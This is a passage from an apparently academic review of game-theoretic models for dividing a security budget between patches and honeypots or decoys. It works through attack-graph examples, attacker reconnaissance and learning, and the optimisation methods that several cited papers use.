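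How a model encodes honeypots matters just as much. In the model by Durkota and colleagues, the defender adds fake hosts to a class of real ones, so an attacker facing one real host and one perfect copy has a 50% chance of being caught. In the game by Sayed and colleagues, a decoy that imitates the right flaw always catches the attacker, even though the real system is still there. A modeller who combines that assumption with a realistic encoding of patches will buy too many honeypots.

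When a honeypot is modelled as blocking a path, the location of honeypots matters more than their number. One honeypot at a junction that every route crosses can be worth more than ten elsewhere, but a honeypot that the attacker can go around is worth nothing. This encoding suits an attacker who recognises and avoids honeypots, like the "competent" attacker in the Active Directory model, but not one who picks at random among similar machines.

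### One budget or two

If a model gives patches and honeypots separate budgets, its solution shows the best use of each but not how to divide money between them. With a single budget, an optimal plan divides the money so that the last unit spent on patches prevents about as much loss as the last unit spent on honeypots. This gives an exchange rate, such as the 1.5 honeypots per patch in the twelve-host network.

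Setting separate budgets for patching and honeypots in advance can weaken the defence. The 15-unit plan for that network spent 6 units on patches and 9 on honeypots, and it deterred the attack. Suppose management instead assigns 10 units to patching and 5 to honeypots. The team patches the six cheap hosts and one expensive one, has 1 unit left that it cannot use, and covers the remaining five hosts with five honeypots. The attacker now succeeds half the time, which makes attacking worthwhile. A modeller with a two-budget program can find the better plan by solving it for every possible split of the total, which is equivalent to using a single budget.

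The model by Sayed and colleagues has neither arrangement. Decoys have a cost, but patching is free and removes one vulnerability at a time. The model therefore produces a list of useful patches but doesn't show how many decoys each is worth.

Goohs and colleagues use a single budget, but it covers only patches. They treat the choice of patches as a knapsack problem, the standard puzzle of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Honeypots can't be added as further items because the knapsack method requires each item to have a value that doesn't depend on the other items, and a honeypot's value depends on which hosts the defender has patched.

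### What a patch costs

Patching a flaw has a fixed cost and a cost that grows with the number of hosts, as in the grid by Goohs and colleagues. If testing takes six hours and installation takes 15 minutes per machine, patching 40 machines takes 16 hours, or 24 minutes each. Patching two takes 6.5 hours, or more than three hours each. The fixed cost favours patching every affected host or none. The twelve-host example priced every host separately, so it made partial patching look more attractive than it often is.

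The price of a patch should also include downtime and the risk that the patch breaks something. A 1% chance of an outage that takes up 200 staff hours adds an expected two hours to the price. For the hospital in the introduction, where a typical patch takes two hours, that doubles the price.

### What a honeypot costs

A honeypot has a setup cost and a running cost. For as long as it stays in place, staff must keep it believable and respond to its alerts. Andy Smith, who runs the deception company Tracebit, warns in ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* that an organisation's own automated systems can trigger false alarms unless someone tunes the decoys, and that careless deployment can introduce new vulnerabilities. According to Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, which describes a standard security control, decoys also need to be isolated so that malicious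 code cannot spread from them to real systems, and some uses may need legal advice.

Suppose the hospital's fake server takes eight hours to build and an hour a week to maintain, and produces two false alarms a week that take half an hour each to check. Once built, it takes two hours a week to run, the same as one patch. Including the build, it takes as much time as 8 patches over a month and 56 over a year. These hours are invented, but any model with a single budget needs a set period over which to count hours, and a longer period increases the time a honeypot takes relative to a patch. The model should also include the benefits over that period, including any zero-day attacks that the honeypot exposes.

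Cutting the analyst hours budgeted for honeypot alerts is a false economy, because a honeypot whose alerts nobody reads no longer detects intruders, though it may still waste their time. TechRadar's *The evolution of cyber deception* advises organisations to assess their analysts' capacity before they start and to feed decoy alerts into the security team's normal procedures.

The security specialist Lenny Zeltser thinks this demand for attention has held deception back. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?* (Zeltser, 2026), published in November, he argues that deception has always been optional and has lost out to controls that frameworks, contracts and insurers require. He quotes a 2018 remark by an analyst that companies saw deception as "just something else on their network that they have to deal with". Zeltser likes the technology and accepts that AI strengthens the case for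 it, because AI finds vulnerabilities too fast for anyone to count on patching them in time. But these urgent problems also leave teams with less attention to spare, and he doubts that deception will become mainstream.

CISA had been more optimistic two months earlier in its first guidance on the subject, *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, called decoys "very low-cost" and suggested that organisations short of staff and money prioritise them (Starks, 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*). CISA advises these organisations to use security tools they already own and to plant items such as fake administrator credentials or a bogus spreadsheet on a shared drive (Zorz, 2026, *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using*). It leaves luring intruders into a controlled environment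 for later because that requires isolated infrastructure, mature logging and skilled staff.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Zeltser makes an exception for cheap, low-effort deployments, and he suggests adding decoys to projects that already have a team's attention, such as work on identity systems. CISA's cheapest suggestions are honeytokens, which are fake data or credentials, but the convincing fake hosts in most of the games cost more. A budget model should therefore price honeytokens and fake hosts separately. A fake password costs almost nothing and raises an alarm if an intruder uses it, but it does not change the odds for an attacker choosing between ten real PCs and one fake.

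## How the attacker explores and replies

Even after pricing every step and defence, the defender has to predict how an attacker will respond to each way of spending the budget. That response depends on what the attacker can learn before and during the attack.

The 2015 game by Durkota and colleagues models this in more detail than most later work. The attacker knows the attack graph and, as in the twelve-host example, how many hosts of each type are fake but not which ones. Durkota and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and defend it as a worst case. Honeypots are the game's only defence, but a patch is easy to add.

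### A plan for every success and failure

Instead of a single route, the attacker chooses a contingent plan, which fixes what to do after every success and every failure. The paper illustrates this with a graph of five actions:

| Action | Chance of success | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a malicious email | 23% | 2 | Access to the internal network, worth 100 |
| Exploit the firewall | 27% | 5 | The same access |
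| Exploit the database | 45% | 5 | Control of the database, worth 1,000 |
| Build a password dictionary | 100% | 11 | Makes password guessing possible |
| Guess the database password | 21% | 9 | Control of the database, worth 1,000 |

The attacker pays even for actions that fail, and both attacks on the database require access to the internal network.

Without honeypots, backward induction starts from the attacker's last resort, guessing the password, which is worth 0.21 × 1,000 − 9, or 201. Having to build the dictionary first reduces this to 190. The database exploit is worth 0.45 × 1,000 + 0.55 × 190 − 5, or about 550, because an attacker whose exploit fails can still guess. One stage earlier, the firewall exploit is worth 0.27 × (100 + 550) − 5, or about 170. The email is worth about 279, including the option to try the firewall if nobody opens the attachment.

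The best plan is therefore to send the email, attack the firewall if that fails, try the database exploit once inside, and guess the password only if the exploit fails. The email comes first because it costs so little, even though it is less likely to work than the firewall attack.

### The chance of touching a honeypot

Honeypots add a risk to each action. The probability that an action touches one is:

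> *h* = 1 − ∏ (*z*ₜ − *x*ₜ)/*z*ₜ

The product covers every host type *t* that the attacker touches for the first time with this action. In the paper's notation, *z*ₜ is the number of hosts of that type, including fakes, and *x*ₜ is the number of fakes (earlier, *x* stood for patches).

Suppose a network has ten real PCs and one fake, and one real database and one fake. An action that touches a PC and a database for the first time has *h* = 1 − (10/11) × (1/2), or about 55%. If the attacker already controls a PC, only the database counts and *h* is 50%.

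Only the first contact with each type of host matters, because the attacker stays with the first host it picks of that type and the attack ends if that host is a honeypot. An attacker who survives the first contact therefore knows that the host is real, so every attack in this game also serves as reconnaissance.

If the action works with probability *p* on a real host, it has three possible outcomes:

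- The attacker touches a honeypot and the attack ends, with probability *h*.
- The action succeeds, with probability *p*(1 − *h*).
- The action fails on a real host and the attacker moves to the next part of the plan, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*).

For the database exploit with one fake database, these probabilities are 50%, 22.5% and 27.5%.

Durkota and colleagues model the attacker's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes. Each state records the actions still worth considering, what the attacker has achieved, and which host types it has interacted with. Solving the model gives the best action in every state, and together these actions form the attacker's best response to a given set of honeypots.

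### Why the best plan is hard to compute

The example above has only five actions. In general, the value of an action depends on which others the attacker has tried and whether they succeeded. Since each action can be untried, successful or failed, a graph with 36 actions could have up to 3³⁶ situations, or about 150 quadrillion. Most graphs rule out many of these, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every graph.

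The 2015 program saves time by storing the value of each situation, because the attacker can often reach the same situation by different sequences of actions. It also skips a branch of the search when even an optimistic estimate of the branch's value, which ignores costs and honeypots, is worse than the value of a plan it has already found.

Another shortcut fixes the order of some actions in advance. When several actions have the same effect, the attacker should start with the one that has the highest ratio of success probability to cost. That ratio is 0.115 for the email and 0.054 for the firewall exploit. When several actions must all succeed, the attacker should start with the one that has the highest ratio of failure probability to cost, so that it spends less on attempts that fail. Durkota and colleagues could not use this shortcut for actions that might touch a honeypot, because such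 actions violate an assumption in its proof.

With these shortcuts, the program solved a graph of 41 actions in under a second, while a general-purpose planner took 3,348 seconds. A graph of 36 actions took the program 406 seconds and the planner 1,951. The larger graph was easier because most of its actions were alternative flaws on a single workstation, which the program could put in order. The smaller graph had eight workstations and many more distinct routes.

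This procedure finds the attacker's reply to one set of honeypots, so the program repeats it for every possible set to compare the defender's options. With seven host types, there are 1,716 ways to place up to six honeypots and 888,030 ways to place up to twenty. Each optional patch would double the number of possible defences, so twenty patches would multiply it by about a million.

### Adding a patch to the graph

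The comparison is still easy to do by hand on the five-action graph. Suppose the defender can add one fake database as a honeypot, remove the database exploit with a patch, or do both. Touching the honeypot ends the attack but carries no other penalty for the attacker.

| Defence | Attacker's expected payoff | Chance of losing the database |
|---|---|---|
| None | 279 | 24.8% |
| One fake database | 157 | 12.4% |
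| Patch for the database exploit | 121 | 9.2% |
| Both | 75 | 4.6% |

The patch removes the attacker's best way into the database, but the attacker can still guess the password. In a model with only one attack route, the patch would look like a complete solution.

Each measure reduces the chance of loss by less once the other is in place. The honeypot, a fake database, lowers it by 12.4 percentage points on its own but by only 4.6 after the patch. The patch lowers it by 15.6 points on its own and by 7.8 after the honeypot. A defender who added the two separate reductions would expect a drop of 28 points, which is more than the whole risk.

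Deterrence depends heavily on the penalty for touching a honeypot. The defender needs 110 fake databases to make an attack on the unpatched database unprofitable if touching a fake one carries no extra penalty, but only three if the penalty is 200, the value Durkota and colleagues used in their 2016 television-company study.

### Honeypots at the bottlenecks

The main case study in the 2015 paper is a small-business network with a server, a database, a VPN gateway for remote staff and several groups of workstations. The database is worth 5,000 to both the attacker and the defender, the server 2,500, the gateway 2,000 and a workstation 1,000. A honeypot costs 2% of the value of the host it imitates.

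The first honeypot should imitate the server, even though the database is worth twice as much. The server is a bottleneck, so a fake one also protects the database behind it. The second should imitate the gateway, which is another bottleneck, and only the third should imitate the database. The largest allocation in the paper's table has two fake databases, two fake servers, a fake gateway and a fake workstation. (The table labels this as five honeypots, but the entries add up to six.)

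Six honeypots gave the lowest total loss, or nine if they cost half as much. Placing the same number at random roughly doubled the loss. The first three accounted for most of the reduction in loss, which is encouraging for a team like the hospital's that could never maintain nine convincing honeypots.

When Durkota and colleagues gave the defender an inaccurate attack graph, moderate errors did little harm. With six honeypots, and with success probabilities off by up to 0.3 and costs and rewards off by up to 30%, a defender who knew the true values could have done only about 17% better. The range for probabilities is wide, since an action that really works 40% of the time could appear in the faulty graph with any probability from 10% to 70%. A defender who knew the true values could have done about 80% better when only the probabilities were wrong, by up to 0.95, and about 30% better when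 only the rewards were wrong, by up to 95%.

However, the faulty graphs always contained the right actions, so the test does not cover missing actions, such as a zero-day or a connection the scanner overlooked. These errors may be more serious because the defender doesn't know there is anything to protect.

### An attacker who is unsure of the network

The 2016 paper by Durkota and colleagues gives the attacker less information. The attacker sees the finished network, honeypots included, but doesn't know what it looked like before the defender added them.

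In a small version of the game, the real network has two possible entry points. Each is a host of type A, where an exploit works 20% of the time, or type B, where it works 80% of the time. The defender adds two honeypots. If the attacker then sees three hosts of type A and one of type B, there are two possible explanations. Both real hosts may be type A, which means the B is a honeypot. Or the real hosts may be one of each type and both honeypots type A, which makes the B the best target. The defender chooses how often to create each situation, and usually does best by leaving the attacker with no clearly best target.

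The television-company example applies this idea to a graph with 61 actions, where the target is a studio computer worth 1,000. With two honeypots, the defender copies the studio computer twice, despite the high price. Bluffing becomes worthwhile only with the third honeypot, when the attacker has to weigh 35 possible networks. This is the case from the introduction in which the attacker avoids a tempting real machine that has no copy, believing there is a 65% chance that it is fake.

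The game does not include patching, which could interfere with the bluff. If the defender visibly patched the lone machine, the attacker would learn that somebody maintains it, which suggests that it is real. The bluff also depends on the attacker not knowing the original network, so it would not work on a former employee with an old network diagram.

Durkota and colleagues also asked 45 researchers, security company employees and malware seminar attendees to devise strategies for the small network. The table gives the defender's average payoff, where a number closer to zero is better.

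| Defence | Against a best response | Against the average respondent's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg equilibrium | −207 | −189 |
| Average respondent's defence | −262 | −164 |
| Uniformly random | −317 | −162 |
| Best response to the respondents | −302 | −111 |

The equilibrium defence did best against a perfect attacker, but against the human respondents it did worse than every other defence, including random honeypot placement. A defence designed around the respondents' habits did much better against them than random placement, but was nearly as weak as random placement against an attacker who understood it. Durkota and colleagues suggest starting with a defence that suits human opponents and moving to the equilibrium as attackers adapt, although this requires the defender to notice the change. Another approach is to model attackers' choices as imperfect, as quantal response does.

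### Probing before the attack

In both of these games, the attacker learns that a host is fake only by attacking it. Real attackers can test a machine first. Píbil and colleagues added this to their 2012 game by letting the attacker probe several machines, with imperfect results, before choosing one to attack. They found that the uniformly random placement of the earliest games is no longer enough when servers differ in value and attackers can probe. *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* (Kiekintveld, Lisý and Píbil, 2015) presents the probing game alongside the basic game and the attack-graph version. In all three, the defender can place honeypots but cannot patch.

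In the 15-unit plan for the twelve-host network, six unpatched hosts and nine honeypots leave the attacker with an expected payoff of zero. Suppose a probe correctly identifies any machine, real or fake, 80% of the time. An attacker who probes one machine and attacks only if it looks real has an expected payoff of 0.32 × 9 − 0.12 × 6, or 2.16, before subtracting the cost of the probe. If the probe costs less than that, the honeypots no longer deter the attacker.

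If the probe is free, the defender needs six honeypots for every unpatched host instead of 1.5. Even a 3-unit patch then costs less than the honeypots it replaces, so patching all twelve hosts is the cheapest deterrent. The same is true whenever a free probe is right more than two-thirds of the time. An attacker who probes the whole network before choosing would do at least as well, which strengthens the case for patching.

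A defender can also try to make the results of probing go out of date. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address Randomization in Decoy-Based Cyber Defense*, Clark, Sun and colleagues study attackers who identify decoys from signs such as slow responses and keep a list of their addresses. Changing the addresses of all machines makes the list useless. Their defence uses decoys and address changes but no patches. In the twelve-host example, changing addresses would force the attacker to repeat the same probe, so it helps most when probing takes a lot of time or resources.

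### An attacker who tries everything

The attackers described so far stop when an attack is no longer worthwhile. *SHARE* (Jajodia, Park and colleagues, 2017) models a "noisy-rich" attacker, who tries every available vulnerability until the network is compromised. An automated tool might behave like this if each attempt uses almost no resources.

No number of honeypots can deter such an attacker, so the defender tries to reduce the expected damage. It adds fake hosts, which Jajodia and colleagues call honey nodes, and apparent vulnerabilities, which give the attacker more false leads to follow. The defender cannot remove real vulnerabilities in this model. That omission is significant because an attacker who tries everything will eventually find any flaw that remains open.

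Jajodia and colleagues also let the attacker learn from blocked attempts, and compare two ways of blocking. Under "Stop Upon Detection", the defender blocks the attacker immediately, so the attacker can work out which action gave it away and avoid it next time. Under "Stop After Delay", the defender waits before blocking, so the attacker cannot tell which action was the mistake. In experiments with real network data and simulated attacks, immediate blocking led to significant damage in the long run, and delay worked better.

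The twelve-host network illustrates the problem with immediate blocking. Suppose an intruder attacks machines in random order and returns after each block with a list of the honeypots it has found. With six unpatched hosts and nine honeypots, it hits an average of only 9/7, or about 1.3, honeypots before it reaches an unpatched host. If the defender patches five of those six hosts, the average rises to 4.5. Patching therefore makes honeypots more useful against a persistent attacker, because there are fewer real targets among them.

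Waiting to block a detected intruder is risky because the intruder may reach real machines in the meantime. Waiting is much easier to justify when the intruder is inside an isolated honeypot than when they also control an employee's PC.

### Attackers who cannot see honeypots and attackers who can

*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by Quang Huy Ngo, simplifies the attacker to handle much larger networks. The attacker's target is the Domain Admin, the account with the highest privileges. The thesis includes a "competent" attacker, who sees and avoids every honeypot, and a "simple" one, who cannot recognise honeypots and picks at random among the shortest routes to the target.

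Against a simple attacker, the defender puts honeypots where they intercept the largest share of the shortest routes, instead of using them to cut off entry points completely. The thesis compares placements of ten honeypots on synthetic networks, including a placement designed as a compromise between defending against each of the two attackers.

| Network | Placement designed for | Simple attacker's success | Competent attacker's success |
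|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 nodes | Simple attacker | 23.3% | 68.2% |
| | Both | 30.3% | 35.6% |
| | Competent attacker | 31.3% | 35.4% |
| 3,123 nodes | Simple attacker | 14.4% | 99.2% |
| | Both | 40.9% | 63.0% |
| | Competent attacker | 46.8% | 60.6% |
| 137,315 nodes | Simple attacker | 60.2% | 100% |
| | Both | 60.2% | 100% |
| | Competent attacker | 85.1% | 100% |

On the first network, the compromise loses the defender 7 percentage points against the simple attacker and gains almost 33 against the competent one. On the second, the defender has to give up more than 26 points to gain 36, so it matters a great deal which attacker is more likely. On the largest network, ten honeypots cannot cut off even one entry point, and a competent attacker always gets through.

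A defender would most want to compare honeypots with repairs in that last case, but the honeypot game does not include repairs. Other chapters of the thesis study removing risky permissions, which also cuts routes to the Domain Admin, but they treat this as a separate problem without honeypots.

The simple attacker's version of the largest network, with almost 1.5 million connections, took about 15 seconds to solve, whereas the 2015 program struggled with a few dozen actions. This is partly because Active Directory networks are tree-like, and partly because neither of Ngo's attackers needs a contingent plan, with no success probabilities to weigh or fallback to choose when an exploit fails.

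The thesis does cover waiting, a kind of exploration that the smaller games leave out. A computer keeps a signed-in user's credentials in memory, where an intruder can steal them. New routes therefore appear and disappear throughout the day, and a patient attacker can use one that was absent when the defender scanned the network. In a test where each sign-in session was present half the time, the competent attacker succeeded 97.2% of the time when honeypots were placed using a single scan. Placements based on many scans reduced this to 88.9%, which matches the estimated optimum.

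A more realistic test used 102 days of sign-in records from a real organisation. With ten honeypots placed using about the first ten days of data, the average success rate for a mix of both attackers was 5.83%. This rate rose during working hours, when more people were signed in, and during a burst of new connections in the sixth week. A defender who uses this method would have to repeat the calculation regularly.

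### How much the attacker's knowledge matters

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) vary the attacker's knowledge while keeping everything else the same. Their defender places intrusion detectors on real machines instead of adding honeypots. Patching is one way to clean up after a detection, but the defender cannot spend the budget on it in advance.

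The attacker is already somewhere in the network and moves while the defender is away. With the rates used in the experiments, each further step has a two-thirds chance of happening before the defender returns, so the attacker completes a two-step route 44% of the time and a five-step route 13% of the time. A detector always catches an attacker who passes through its machine. Kouam and Rass compare three levels of knowledge:

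- A fully informed attacker knows where every detector is.
- A blind attacker treats every possible placement as equally likely.
- A belief-based attacker has its own estimate of where the detectors are, which the defender may have influenced by leaking misleading information.

On the attack graph of an industrial mobile robot, the best placement was the same in all three cases. Most routes pass through a few bottlenecks, so better information helps the attacker little. With five detectors, the attacker succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded only the shortest routes.

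The results differed on Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application whose graph has 33 nodes and several independent routes. The best placement there depended on what the attacker believed. The most valuable positions were those that several routes shared, such as a database that attackers could reach in two ways. Five well-placed detectors reduced the attacker's success to 9%, compared with 27.5% for guarding the shortest routes. As a rough test, if a few machines lie on nearly every route, a defender gains little by estimating what the attacker knows.

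Kouam and Rass use a small example to argue that misleading the attacker can be better than preparing for a fully informed one. An attack succeeds 80% of the time on either of two short routes, through B or C, and 35% of the time on a longer one. The defender has only one detector, so a fully informed attacker takes whichever short route is unguarded and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender convinces the attacker that the detector is more likely to be at C but puts it at B, the attacker goes through B and meets the detector.

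The comparison makes commitment look worse than it is because Kouam and Rass allow only fixed placements, arguing that organisations find it hard to randomise. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between B and C, an attacker who knows the odds but not the result succeeds only 40% of the time. This halves the risk without deception, and it is also safer because a deception plan can fail badly if the attacker doesn't believe the leak.

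These results apply only partly to honeypots. An attacker who passes through a machine with a perfect detector is always caught, but one who chooses between a real database and a fake one gets through half the time. For a fully informed attacker, a detector acts as a roadblock, so its closest equivalent in this budget problem is a patch that closes the machine to intruders.

### Learning who the attacker is

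The defender can explore too. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Park and Dagher, models attackers of low, medium and high skill, who may have different targets. The defender doesn't know which types it faces, so it starts by assigning them equal probabilities, watches which exploits they use, and moves its honeypots after every round.

In the case study, low-skill attackers can use only the four cheapest of eight exploits, medium-skill attackers can use six, and high-skill attackers can use all eight. If the defender sees an exploit that costs 5, it can rule out a low-skill attacker. If medium- and high-skill attackers are equally likely to use that exploit, there is a 50% chance of each. If the exploit costs 9, the defender knows the attacker is high-skill.

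Park and Dagher simulated pairs of attackers on a network of 15 nodes. When a high-skill and a medium-skill attacker pursued the same target, both got through in the first round. The honeypots stopped the medium-skill attacker from the second round onward and the high-skill attacker from the third onward. Low-skill attackers failed from the start. On larger networks, their method generally did better than placing honeypots on the most valuable nodes or at random. With a single honeypot it sometimes did worse, because the defender's first guess was uninformed.

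The best placement also depends on how quickly the model lowers a node's value with distance from the targets, a rate that is hard to measure. In the case study, the value falls by 60% with every step. A node next to a target worth 20 is worth 8, a node two steps away is worth 3.2, and a node three steps away is worth 1.28, which is less than the honeypot's price of 3. Honeypots therefore tend to end up close to the targets. In the larger experiments, the best plan had no honeypots when the value fell by 70% or more per step.

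This model also omits patching, although information about the attacker's skill would help a defender plan patches. If most attackers have only cheap exploits, patching the flaws those exploits use closes many routes at once. Against a highly skilled attacker, the same patches may only make the attacker switch to a more expensive exploit. A defender who is still unsure of the attacker's skill might prefer to start with honeypots and move them after learning more.

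The quick success in these simulations depends on attackers revealing their skill and keeping the same goals. A skilled attacker could hide by using cheap exploits for as long as possible, and Park and Dagher acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold if attackers adapt quickly. Jajodia and colleagues found that the defender did better by reacting more slowly to attackers who learn from being blocked.

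## Allocating both measures on larger networks

Durkota and colleagues could find the best honeypots for a small business by checking every possible placement. This becomes impractical once the defender can also patch. Suppose a defender can install any of 20 patches and put honeypots in up to four of 30 places. The 1,048,576 sets of patches and 31,931 sets of honeypots combine into about 33 billion plans. If it takes a tenth of a second to work out the attacker's best response to each plan, checking them all takes 106 years. A budget that limits the defender to ten patches still leaves 59% of the plans to check.

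The hospital from the introduction has far more options. Its 80 hours are enough for 40 patches a week, and there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 40 flaws from 300.

The value of each measure depends on the others, so the defender has to compare whole plans rather than rate the 20 patches and 30 honeypot sites one at a time. Researchers have tried several ways to do this without listing every plan.

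### Firewalls and honeypots

Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues (2018) object in *Hybrid Adversarial Defense* that most earlier work treated honeypots as a network's only defence. In their Stackelberg-style game, the defender combines honeypots with traditional defences such as firewalls and intrusion detection systems, which stand in for patching. The defender uses a model of the attacker, who need not be fully rational, to try to maximise "undamaged asset value", the value of everything the attacker fails to compromise.

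They argue that a defender cannot place the two kinds of defence independently, and an invented example shows why. A hospital's radiology department holds assets worth 60 and its pharmacy holds assets worth 40. A firewall closes a department completely, and a honeypot catches half of the attackers who enter. The attacker knows where both defences are and raids the one department where it expects to gain more.

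| Firewall | Honeypot | Attacker goes to | Expected undamaged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Radiology | 40 |
| Radiology | None | Pharmacy | 60 |
| None | Radiology | Pharmacy | 60 |
| Radiology | Radiology | Pharmacy | 60 |
| Pharmacy | Radiology | Radiology | 70 |
| Radiology | Pharmacy | Pharmacy | 80 |

Patching and honeypots each do the most good in radiology when used alone. Two teams that plan separately would therefore both choose radiology, and the second team's work would add nothing.

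Chakraborty and colleagues prove that finding the best joint placement is NP-hard, so they use a greedy algorithm, which adds one measure at a time, each time choosing the one that helps most. It quickly found placements close to the best on both real company networks and simulated ones.

A greedy algorithm can still choose a suboptimal allocation. In the hospital example, the firewall and the honeypot are equally good first purchases. If the algorithm starts with the firewall in radiology, it then puts the honeypot in the pharmacy and reaches 80. If it starts with the honeypot in radiology instead, it can reach at most 70.

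Greedy algorithms are safest when measures have diminishing returns, meaning that no measure becomes more useful after the defender adds another. If all the measures also cost the same, a greedy algorithm is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the greatest possible improvement. Patches and honeypots do not always have diminishing returns. In the twelve-host network, patching six hosts achieved nothing without honeypots, but the same patches were well worth buying once the defender had enough honeypots.

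### Guarded connections and fake ones

*Harnessing the Power of Deception in Attack Graph-Based Security Games* (Milani, Shen and colleagues, 2020) presents a game in which the defender can change what the attacker sees. The attacker moves along the connections of an attack graph with no loops. The defender has separate budgets for protection and deception.

The defender protects the network by spreading effort over its connections. In a computer network, this effort might be time spent monitoring. An effort of 0.3 on a connection gives the defender a 30% chance of interrupting an attacker there. Protection takes the place of patching in this model, but it is closer to intrusion detection because it repairs nothing.

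The defender can spend the deception budget on hiding a real connection, adding a fake one or changing how valuable a target looks. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers showcase the role of deception at conference* describes these as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. A fake connection works much like a honeypot because an attacker who follows it fails. The defender doesn't know whether an attacker is "weak" and believes every deception or "powerful" and believes none, only how likely each type is.

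A small example in the paper has four targets worth 7, 2, 2 and 1, and two equally likely types of attacker. Without any defence, the defender loses 7. Guarding the connection to the most valuable target reduces the expected loss to just under 2. If the defender then uses all three kinds of deception to send the weak attacker down a fake connection, the expected loss falls to just under 1, all of it from the powerful attacker.

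Another example shows how badly a greedy algorithm can fail. The attacker's best route is worth 24.39, and adding either of two fake connections alone does not change that. Together, they appear to the attacker to complete a second route. If the defender also raises the apparent value of a target on this route from 10 to 15, the attacker expects to gain 25, takes the fake route and fails. The defender's loss drops from 24.39 to zero. A greedy algorithm might never add the first fake connection, because it has no benefit on its own.

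Milani and colleagues also prove that choosing the deceptions is NP-hard. In their proof, the attacker moves through a network in stages and can collect a prize at each one. The defender must hide several connections to deny a prize, and the number varies by prize. Choosing which prizes to deny on a limited budget is then the knapsack problem. The proof does not involve protection, so the problem is hard even when the defender has no protection effort to allocate.

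#### The mixed-integer program

For networks where a single step leads from an entry point to a target, Milani and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, for example 1 if the defender hides a connection and 0 if not. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Assume that the weak attacker chooses one particular connection and the powerful attacker another.
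2. Find the best defence for which those choices really are the attackers' best responses.
3. Repeat for the other pairs of choices and keep the best defence.

On a network of 80 nodes, this would normally mean solving about 1.28 million programs. The algorithm skips any group of pairs that cannot beat the best defence found so far, so it solved only 4.6 on average. A typical network took less than four minutes, and the slowest took about 13.

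#### The neural search

Attacks with many steps involve too many routes for this method, so Milani and colleagues split the problem in two. A genetic algorithm decides which connections to hide or add by repeatedly combining and randomly altering the better plans in a set of candidates. For each candidate, a second program adjusts the protection effort and the apparent values. An attack graph without loops has the same layout as a simple neural network, so standard neural-network software can make these adjustments in small steps toward a lower loss.

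Small steps do not work against a perfectly rational attacker, who ignores a slight change in value until one route overtakes another and then switches completely. Milani and colleagues therefore assume quantal response, in which the attacker picks better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing option *a*, with payoff *U*(*a*), is:

> *P*(*a*) = *e*^(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ *e*^(λ*U*(*b*))
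>
> where the sum covers every available option *b*.

λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best option. If two options are worth 9 and 8 to the attacker, an attacker with λ = 0 picks at random, one with λ = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and one with λ = 5 picks it 99%. Milani and colleagues use λ = 5 in their experiments, so their attacker almost always picks the best option unless another is very close in value.

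#### What deception added

On one-step networks, the mixed-integer program gave the defender an average loss of 6.85 with protection alone and 2.29 with protection and deception. The neural search came fairly close, with an average loss of 3.02. On general networks of 10 to 50 nodes, the neural search reduced the loss to 3.35, compared with 8.60 for an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and 10.44 for doing nothing.

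Milani and colleagues added the deception budget to a fixed amount of protection and did not test deception alone, so the drop from 6.85 to 2.29 does not show that a defender should move money from protection to deception. Their results are more useful for deciding how to spend the deception budget. Adding or hiding a connection cost 1 unit, and changing a target's apparent value by one point cost 0.1. On one-step networks, a deception budget of 1 was almost as good as an unlimited one, because it paid for one fake connection. In the best plans on 16-node networks, the defender never hid a real connection, and changes in apparent value were most useful for making a fake connection more tempting.

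The advantage of a budget of 1 shrank quickly on densely connected networks, which have few gaps where a fake connection could go. It would also shrink if most attackers were powerful, since powerful attackers ignore fake connections.

### Decoy values and attack costs

In *Optimal Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense with Deception in Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Ma, Han and colleagues allow the attack graph to have any shape and attack steps to fail or lead somewhere unexpected. The defender sets the apparent value of each decoy and adds to the cost of selected attack steps. The added costs represent patching, although an attacker who accepts them can still attempt every step. Separate caps limit the total value of the decoys and the total added cost. Their earlier version, *Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (2023), did not cap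 the added costs.

#### From two levels to one

Ma and colleagues reduce this bilevel problem to a single level by replacing the attacker's part with conditions that hold exactly when the attacker is playing a best response.

In a simplified, invented case, an attacker has to choose between a real server worth 10 and a decoy. The defender can add a cost *x* of up to 2 to the attack on the real server, and can give the decoy an apparent value *y* of up to 9. Let *m*_R and *m*_D be the probabilities that the attacker chooses the real server and the decoy, and let *V* be the attacker's best available payoff. The attacker is playing a best response when:

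> *V* ≥ 10 − *x* and *V* ≥ *y*
>
> *m*_R × (*V* − 10 + *x*) = 0 and *m*_D × (*V* − *y*) = 0
>
> *m*_R + *m*_D = 1, and neither probability is negative

The first line requires that no option give the attacker a payoff above *V*. The second requires that the attacker use an option only if its payoff is exactly *V*. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The defender can now choose *x*, *y*, *V* and both probabilities to maximize *m*_D in a single problem.

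If the defender adds no cost, the attacker's payoff is 10 from the real server and at most 9 from the decoy, so the attacker never chooses the decoy. With *x* = 2 and *y* = 9, the payoff from the real server falls to 8 and the attacker always chooses the decoy. The defender needs both measures here, because without a decoy the attacker would still attack the real server despite the added cost.

The full version has one variable for how often the attacker takes each action in each situation, and one value of *V* for each situation. The conditions in the second line make the problem hard to solve, because each requires at least one of its two factors to be zero and the solver must determine which. Even so, a commercial solver needed only 0.17 seconds for a problem on a grid of 36 squares and 0.89 seconds for one on a grid of 100.

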